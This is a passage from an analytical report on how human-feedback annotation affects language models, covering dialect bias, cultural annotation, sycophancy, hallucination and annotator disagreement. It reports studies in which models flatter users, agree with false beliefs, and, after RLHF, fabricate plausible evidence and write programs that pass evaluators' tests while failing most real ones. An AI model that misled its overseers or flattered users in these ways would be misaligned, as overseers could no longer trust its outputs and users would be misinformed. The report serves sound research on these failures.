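For comparison, Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about African Americans by name. They tested GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, and GPT-3.5, which was. Favourability is measured on a scale from −2 to 2 and averaged over the five adjectives most strongly associated with the group or dialect.

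| Prompt | Model | Top five adjectives | Favourability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the race | GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | −0.22 |
| | GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | 1.05 |
| Shows only the dialect | GPT-3 | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | −1.15 |
| | GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | −1.03 |

Overt stereotypes improved greatly, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism. They also write that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the increase they measured between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was small and not statistically significant. It is safer to say that feedback left covert prejudice roughly unchanged.

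The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. Overall, the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested convicted defendants in 68.7% of trials when the only evidence was a text in AAE, compared with 62.1% when the text was in standard English. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training one base model, Llama 3 8B, on Anthropic's preference data with DPO and two other methods. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of covert associations much. Llama 3 linked AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones, which differs from the pattern Hofmann and colleagues found. Overt associations shifted more easily. Training also had little effect on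 covert bias when the researchers used Mistral as the base model, trained for three times as long, or switched to two other preference datasets.

### A bias that no single answer reveals

An annotator can mark down an overtly racist sentence such as "Black people are lazy", but covert prejudice is less obvious. Suppose two users ask about a neighbour with schizophrenia, one in standard English and one in AAE. The answer to the AAE user is just as accurate, but it assumes less education and leaves out a sentence about treatment that the other answer includes. Either answer could be acceptable by itself. The unfairness is in the difference between them, which an annotator would normally not see because the two answers would go to different annotators, if anyone labelled them at all.

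Convicting one defendant on thin evidence may be wrong, but it doesn't show that dialect influenced the verdict. An auditor would need about 800 verdicts for each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between conviction rates of 68.7% and 62.1% with a standard significance test.

The usual training loss doesn't help either, because it compares rewards for two answers to one prompt and doesn't require a model to treat two versions of a prompt alike. In principle, annotators could still produce equal treatment by applying the same standard to prompts in African American English (AAE) and standard English, but they would need to see enough AAE prompts and notice when they treated the two differently. A more direct method would be to show them both versions of a prompt with both answers and ask whether the difference between the answers is justified.

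### Tests on more recent models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-4 models on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They gave AAE tweets worse scores than standard ones. The gap was larger when the two versions were presented side by side, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. The last result differs from Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt prejudice was weaker than covert prejudice, perhaps because Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect.

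*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found less bias in some decisions in a smaller test of Claude Haiku, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on 15 pairs of sentences. Dialect made little difference to which of two jobs the models assigned, or to whether they predicted that the speaker would get into trouble. But when asked to infer a speaker's background, AAE led them to suggest limited schooling and lower social status. With only 15 pairs, the test would probably miss a gap as small as the one in conviction rates.

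Researchers are also adapting the method to other decisions and dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test with three housing scenarios and 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, two of them Nigerian. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, but these may still exaggerate or omit features of real speech because a language model wrote them.

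Kondapally and colleagues' results show that covert dialect bias persists in models released after GPT-3.5. However, the three models they tested and those in the 15-pair test are small or no longer new, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### Annotators who know the place

A developer can also recruit annotators who already have the relevant context. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, did this for law and custom in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams wrote prompts that combine a short text with a picture, and people translated them into local languages, which brought the total to 6,448 prompts. In one, a user shows a clock and asks "Should I gift this?" In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral, so an encouraging answer is physically safe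 but insulting. In another, a traveller wants to pack an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore.

Three bilingual annotators who had lived in the place judged each answer in a sample. They first decided whether the answer encouraged physical danger, illegal acts or other material harm under local conditions, and then whether it suited local customs and values. They used a separate severity scale for each judgement.

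Judging cultural fit separately from safety revealed failures that a safety score would have missed. On English prompts for Pakistan, one model had no recorded safety violations but scored 0.41 for cultural inappropriateness, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. An automatic judge gave that score, apparently based on only 17 prompts, so the exact value is unreliable. However, the same model did worse on cultural fit than on safety in all 14 combinations of place and language.

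The annotators agreed very closely in Bangladesh and Singapore, where Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 1.00, but only moderately in India, Pakistan and Taiwan (roughly 0.35 to 0.65). In Korea, alpha was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Parrish and colleagues take the Korean result as a sign that cultural judgements vary within a country. But contractors labelled the English prompts and the project's research partners, mostly graduate students, labelled the Korean ones, so the gap may come from the annotators rather than the language. Annotators with local experience also don't necessarily represent the whole country. Those in Singapore belonged to Malay and Tamil language groups, which left out the Chinese majority.

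Parrish and colleagues used the human labels to improve the automatic judge's instructions and examples. The changes raised its accuracy by 18.9% on cultural fit and 4.7% on safety, relative to its starting accuracy. But for models with few violations, the judge still missed about two-thirds of the violations people found.

Pluralis shows that local annotators can help evaluate models, but the project didn't train an assistant on their labels. It also didn't have outsiders label the same answers, so it can't show how much local knowledge changed the labels.

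### Do fairer labels make fairer models?

Biased labels can make a model more biased, as with the hate speech classifiers and Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with signed answers, in which DPO turned a moderate preference for certain names into an almost exclusive one. But removing bias from the labels won't necessarily remove it from the model. The classifiers learned what counts as offensive mainly from the labels, so corrected labels should help them considerably, although Sap and colleagues did not retrain one to check. A language model has already learned associations from enormous amounts of web text before it sees any labels. Fair labels might add no new prejudice but leave the existing prejudice intact, which would fit the lack of significant improvement in InstructGPT's social bias.

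AAE is rare in training text, with shares between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Barnhart and colleagues tested more exposure to the dialect as a possible remedy. They had GPT-3.5 translate Anthropic's preference data into AAE, then trained one model only on the translation and another on an equal mixture of translated and original data. The covert associations kept the same general pattern.

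This null result is evidence against exposure to AAE as a quick fix, but it is weaker evidence about whether corrected labels would help. The translation changed the dialect of each prompt and both of its answers but kept the original label. Training could therefore reward the better of two AAE answers without ever rewarding the model for treating speakers of AAE and standard English alike.

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give both versions of each tweet the scores it had originally given the standard version. This reduced the average gap for only some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. The improvement did not hold consistently when the model rated the two versions side by side, and the bias remained pronounced when the prompt named the dialect. It is hard to say which traits improved, because the paper's introduction and a figure caption each list five, and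 only sophistication is on both lists.

In that experiment, the model produced the training targets, which were for rating tweets rather than answering users. To test context for annotators, researchers would have to give the same AAE and standard prompts to two groups, only one of which knew the dialect, then train the same base model on each set of labels. They could then use matched tweets to check whether covert prejudice had changed, and a separate set of abusive AAE messages to check whether the model had become too lenient. None of the studies discussed here ran this test.

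### Could demographic cues add new stereotypes?

Telling annotators that an author is probably Black may replace one bias with another. Some might excuse real abuse, including abuse of other Black people, because they assume such language is normal in the group. The cue can also be wrong. In the data that Sap and colleagues used, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at only 0.21 with whether its author identified as African American. Many African Americans don't always use the dialect, and some people who use it aren't African American.

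Leaving out the cue doesn't make the labels neutral. Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that people can often recognise AAE speakers as Black from their speech alone and attach racial stereotypes to them. An annotator who sees only the text may therefore guess that the author is Black without learning what the words mean in the dialect.

A developer could reduce the risk by explaining the language and saying nothing about race. In the 2019 experiment, telling annotators about dialect lowered ratings of "offensive to anyone" as much as telling them about race did. However, the instructions for the dialect group also linked dialect to race, so the experiment didn't test the effect of explaining dialect alone. A glossary of the words in question would not need to make that link. Annotators who speak the dialect would need no cue, although they would bring the views of their own age group,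 class or region.

The risk of stereotyping is greater when the annotator is a language model. Naseem and colleagues attached demographic profiles to prompts and had models rate how safe each prompt was. They also used profiles to generate new prompts. Their example for a young Asian woman at college in a city is a question about ethical debates over sustainable fashion. The best rater's scores changed little with the profile, which the researchers treat as a sign of robustness. But they had no ratings from people who fitted the profiles, so the model may have ignored information that would have mattered to those people.

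Naming the dialect made human annotators more lenient towards AAE but made Kondapally and colleagues' models harsher. The human annotators had also read that certain words were harmless, while the models received only the name of the dialect, as far as the paper describes. Developers who use AI feedback should therefore test a note about dialect on the model that will do the labelling, because a note that works with crowdworkers may not work with that model.

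## Does better annotation make models more truthful?

Suppose the user with the new neighbour had written, "People with schizophrenia are violent, so I'm right to be worried, aren't I?" One answer agrees and praises the user's caution. The other says that most people with schizophrenia never hurt anyone. An annotator may prefer the first answer because it seems kinder, or because she believes the same myth. Her label then accurately records her preference, but it trains the reward model to score a false answer above a true one.

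A developer could instead ask the annotator which answer is more accurate. That would help if she had recognised the myth and chosen the kinder answer anyway. If she believes the myth, she will give the same label, and only evidence, more time or more expertise could change it.

### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. The researchers then estimated how far each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors mattered much less, probably because they take more work to find than a refusal.

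Asking about factual errors directly did not fully solve this. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Once they had decided that an answer was bad, they apparently expected to find other faults in it.

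In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' labels. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not a neutral standard, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

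Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, even though different people gave the two sets of ratings. This may be because good answers tend to sound more confident. But a reward model trained on the quality ratings can't distinguish justified from unjustified confidence, and it can learn to detect a confident tone much more easily than accuracy.

### Do preference labels reward agreement?

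Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether annotators had encouraged this behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted the formula

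P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and α is the feature's weight. A weight of 0.24 raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which is about the largest effect that any feature had. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances, so the labels rewarded both.

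Agreeing with the user conflicts with being truthful when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, though these corrections may have scored lower because they were unhelpful. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

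Crowdworkers without internet access, judging the same kind of pair, tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the prompts, so they had no personal reason to prefer an answer that agreed with the prompt. When they chose a false answer, they probably either shared the misconception or found the argument convincing.

The reward model selected truthful answers more often when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation. Its training had evidently given it some ability to recognise the truth, but had not taught it to reward truthful answers enough without such a request.

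Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with the user is often the right response. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. It covers Anthropic's data, votes by Chatbot Arena users, and Community Alignment, a dataset labelled by annotators in five countries.

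| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits the factual rows, but Chatbot Arena's largest figure is for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate. The comparison also has no row for false factual claims, which would provide the most direct evidence on truthfulness. A weak preference in the labels could still have a strong effect on the model, because training can amplify a shared bias.

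Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with a user's false belief before RLHF. For the ideal solution to the RLHF objective,

change in p = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where m is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing or correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If m is twice as high for agreement and the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, it ends at 46%. If it starts at 1%, it ends at only 2%. A model that already corrects nearly every false belief therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

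Strong preferences count for more than mild ones, because the reward gap between two answers depends on the log odds of annotators' choices. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or −0.09, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction, even though most annotators choose agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

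Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of attempts made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. This test doesn't show that annotators caused the problem, because a reward model can give a false answer the higher score even if its training labels were sound.

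The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone who holds a false belief may both state it in the prompt and reward answers that agree with it. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, which would fit the high figure for invalid moral claims, but Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote theirs, and their figure was much lower.

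### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

InstructGPT invented less information than GPT-3, so human feedback can coincide with greater accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied harder tasks, where annotators are more likely to miss mistakes. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. The study had an independent standard of correctness for both tasks, using answers from several people without a time limit for the questions and an average of 34 tests for each program.

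The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks their evaluators made. The evaluators then judged 250 items from each model before and after RLHF. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more if they were right.

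| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The annotators whose judgements trained the reward model in that case had no time limit, so unhurried labelling was not enough to prevent the problem.

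The trained question-answering model still fabricated evidence, but more plausibly. It also quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted itself less. Programs became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

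Carelessness probably doesn't explain the increase in errors. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, and 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors than before, depending on the task and reward.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. These models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is close to a direct test of label quality, because accurate rewards replaced rewards based on human approval. But the test was possible only because the correct answers already existed, and it covered just two tasks and models with 7 billion parameters.

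### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company had recognised the problem by 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT‑4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

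A thumbs-up, unlike a trained annotator's label, comes from the user whose own beliefs or feelings are involved. That user has no guidelines, usually sees only one answer, and doesn't have to check it. Developers don't select users for their judgement, and the users who click may not be typical. A trained annotator may still believe a confident falsehood, but a developer can instruct her to reward corrections and give her time to check for errors.

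The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its measures of success in such trials include thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model trained to win users' approval could be expected to do well on these. Its other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

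Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even if the statistics looked good.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish the effect of each change separately, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the thumbs-up ratings caused. The incident is still good evidence that user approval can miss a serious fault.

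### Changing the question, the evidence or the annotator

The easiest remedy is to change the criteria for labelling responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much this matters, using an AI judge instead of human annotators. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. One set included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For every value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that favoured that value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

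Models trained to show these values agreed with users inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, so the instructions had a modest effect on the models' behaviour. The researchers had picked values likely to produce an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

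When annotators can't tell whether a claim is true, better instructions don't help, but evidence can. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web, gave references with its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite gave quotations from its sources. With this evidence, annotators can judge whether a source supports a claim without knowing the answer themselves.

However, a source may be wrong, or the model may quote a passage that gives a misleading impression of the whole. Evidence is also of limited use to evaluators who lack time to read it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passage but only three minutes, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers after RLHF. A typical reader would have needed roughly 15 minutes to read the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. Evaluators also need expertise, which Sparrow's raters often lacked.

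Labelling each claim separately shows the reward model which statements are false. If an answer with nine true statements and one false one simply loses a comparison, the model can't tell which statement was at fault. But labelling every claim takes more work, and an annotator with three minutes to check ten claims has only 18 seconds for each. Narrower questions also don't remove the influence of tone, since assertive wording misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers even when they were asked specifically about factual errors.

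One way to reduce that influence is to check whether a claim is true before judging the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader does this, and it matched expert judgements of inappropriate agreement on 92.9% of 99 test items. The same order could help human annotators, but the study did not test this.

AI critics are meant to help annotators find mistakes. OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, points out possible bugs in a program so that a person can check them. This should help when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm, as when the critic supplies an input that crashes the program. It should help less if the critic makes the same mistake as the model, and a critic that reports nonexistent faults could lead the annotator to reject a correct answer. According to Wen and colleagues, most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

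They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, without an annotator. The method they adapted had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

A developer can also leave the labels alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting

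β log(m_agree / m_correct)

from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief is the smallest correction that stops RLHF from making such agreement more common. With β at 0.1 and m twice as high for agreement, the penalty is only 0.07. They have not tested this version in training. It also requires the developer to know which of the user's beliefs are false, so it removes a reward for flattery but doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

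### Correct demonstrations can teach a model to guess

An accurate demonstration can still make a model less truthful. Suppose an annotator looks up an obscure date and writes it into her example answer. The model learns to state a date that nothing in its earlier training supports. It may also learn to make unsupported claims more generally, which users experience as hallucination.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short questions such as who founded an organisation. They checked which facts the model knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and taking 17 answers per set. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained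 only correct answers but had different proportions of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training as accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. When they continued until it had memorised every example, the harm was considerable. In a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the questions it had originally known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

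A simple regression described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. Learning an unknown fact therefore did slightly more harm than learning a known one did good. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data, so the model was not merely confusing similar facts.

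Removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage. But training only on the facts that the model already answered most reliably gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for facts that it had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Training on those less reliable facts apparently helped the model make better use of what it had only partly learned.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing the answers to "I don't know". The table shows the effect when half of the training facts were unknown. I converted their percentages into results per 100 test questions and rounded them.

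| Label for unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Correct answer | Continued to the end | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | Continued to the end | 34 | 21 | 44 |

The model gave fewer correct answers but made fewer than half as many false statements. The label "I don't know" produced the more truthful model, even though an annotator who knew the answer would rightly consider that label less informative. The quality of a demonstration therefore depends partly on what the model already knows, which the annotator usually can't see.

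FLAME, a factuality-aware training method from 2024, addresses this by having the pretrained model write its own demonstrations for factual questions. For preference training, it adds pairs labelled for accuracy by an automatic system that checks individual claims against retrieved text. Neither change improves the ability of human annotators. Gekhman and colleagues cite evidence for the first change: a model became less factual when trained on demonstrations from a version that could consult retrieved documents than when trained on demonstrations from the pretrained model alone. Good sources can therefore help an annotator choose between answers, but they can also lead to demonstrations that the model can't support from its own knowledge.

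Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only short answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work that suggests a mechanism in which learning new facts makes the names in them more probable, even in unrelated contexts.

### Do the effects persist in newer models?

Sycophancy varies with how open the user seems to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The models wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time on average when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. If the models' responses depended only on accuracy, the two rates would be equal.

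Individual models inappropriately agreed with between 0.2% and 48% of the messages. Adding a short profile that matched the user raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Since some models scored close to zero, training on human feedback doesn't necessarily leave a model highly sycophantic. The test can't show whether better labels caused the low scores, because the models also differ in size, data and training method. The messages and profiles were synthetic, so these rates don't measure sycophancy in ordinary conversations.

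The evidence on the other effects is older. Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, and Wen and colleagues trained models that were small even by 2024 standards. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, so annotators should have fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors may be harder to recognise. We can't tell from either experiment which change matters more.

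## Which judgements should count when annotators disagree?

When annotators disagree about a fact, evidence can sometimes show who is right. It helps less when they disagree because they read a question differently or care about different things.

PRISM, the international collection of chatbot ratings, contains a likely mistake. A chatbot repeated the user's prompt word for word, and one annotator scored this answer 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect she gave the 47 without reading carefully. If two annotators had given those scores, a developer could safely discard the 47.

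An ambiguous question can have two correct answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Consensus* that people asked when Malaysia became independent can reasonably accept either date. An answer that explained both would remove the disagreement.

Annotators who all understand a question can still disagree because their values differ. When one user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer listed some and the other called physical discipline unacceptable. Annotators may choose differently between these answers because they disagree about how people should treat animals.

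### How much disagreement comes from mistakes?

The pet question is from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. Annotators chose different winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference.

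The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out some rarer causes and one that overlaps with the last row.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear or incomplete prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
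| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but their method probably overestimates how many disagreements come from preferences. Nearly any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for a split even if one annotator clicked at random. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6.

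### What each rule does to five ratings

Suppose five annotators rate the toxicity of two answers to the same prompt from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (very toxic). The first answer gets ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the second gets a 2 from everyone. A developer wants to train a model to prefer the less toxic answer, but which answer counts as less toxic depends on how she combines the ratings.

| Rule | Label for the disputed answer | Preferred answer in training |
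|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | The disputed one |
| Average, rounded | 3 | The other one |
| Full consensus | None | Neither, because the disputed answer drops out |
| One rating at random | 1 or 5 | The disputed one, with a probability of 60% |
| Keep every rating | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | The disputed one in three pairs, the other in two |

Majority voting ignores how strongly the two objectors feel. Averaging lets them prevail, because each rates the disputed answer three points above the other one, while the remaining annotators rate it only one point below. Averaging is reasonable if everyone uses the scale in the same way, but it gives more influence to people who favour extreme ratings. Consensus filtering removes the cases on which a developer most needs guidance.

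Even when every rating is kept in the data, the trained model may not reflect the disagreement. The Bradley–Terry formula turns three wins out of five into odds of 3 to 2. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective raises those odds to the tenth power. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would then give the disputed one about 58 times as often as the other, although two out of five annotators found it very toxic.

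### Testing the rules on seven models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with each of these rules. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. Raters differed on about 85% of the answers, although this includes differences as small as a 4 versus a 5.

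The researchers used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The last column is estimated from the study's overall counts because the paper doesn't report the size of each training set.

| Rule | Fall in toxicity | Toxicity labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
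| Average | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rating at random | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus | 0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But they did not hold dataset size constant. Keeping every rating left about three times as many labels as majority voting and about 20 times as many as full consensus, so consensus filtering may have done badly mainly because it left so few labels to train on.

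The result for averaging is better evidence for their conclusion. Like majority voting, averaging leaves one label per answer, but it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. Since an average also discards who disagreed with whom, the information that helped may have been how toxic people found an answer overall.

This study also gave majority voting little chance to work. With about three raters and five possible ratings, an answer can easily get a 1, a 3 and a 5. The researchers broke such ties at random, so their majority vote was often just one person's rating, which would explain why the two rules gave similar results. A fairer test would use a larger panel of raters answering yes or no.

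All of the prompts concerned gender. An "uncensored" model wrote the answers that people rated, sometimes under instructions to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Safety restrictions had also been removed from the seven trained models, so the results may not apply to an assistant that is already rarely toxic. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on only 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time.

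### Rating scales and groups of raters

Ali and colleagues also tested coarser scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging categories in the original ratings, not by collecting new ones, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The experiment therefore shows that discarding detail after collection made the reduction in toxicity smaller. It doesn't show whether people would have given better or worse labels if they had seen only two options.

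The researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups to see whether it matters who does the rating. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

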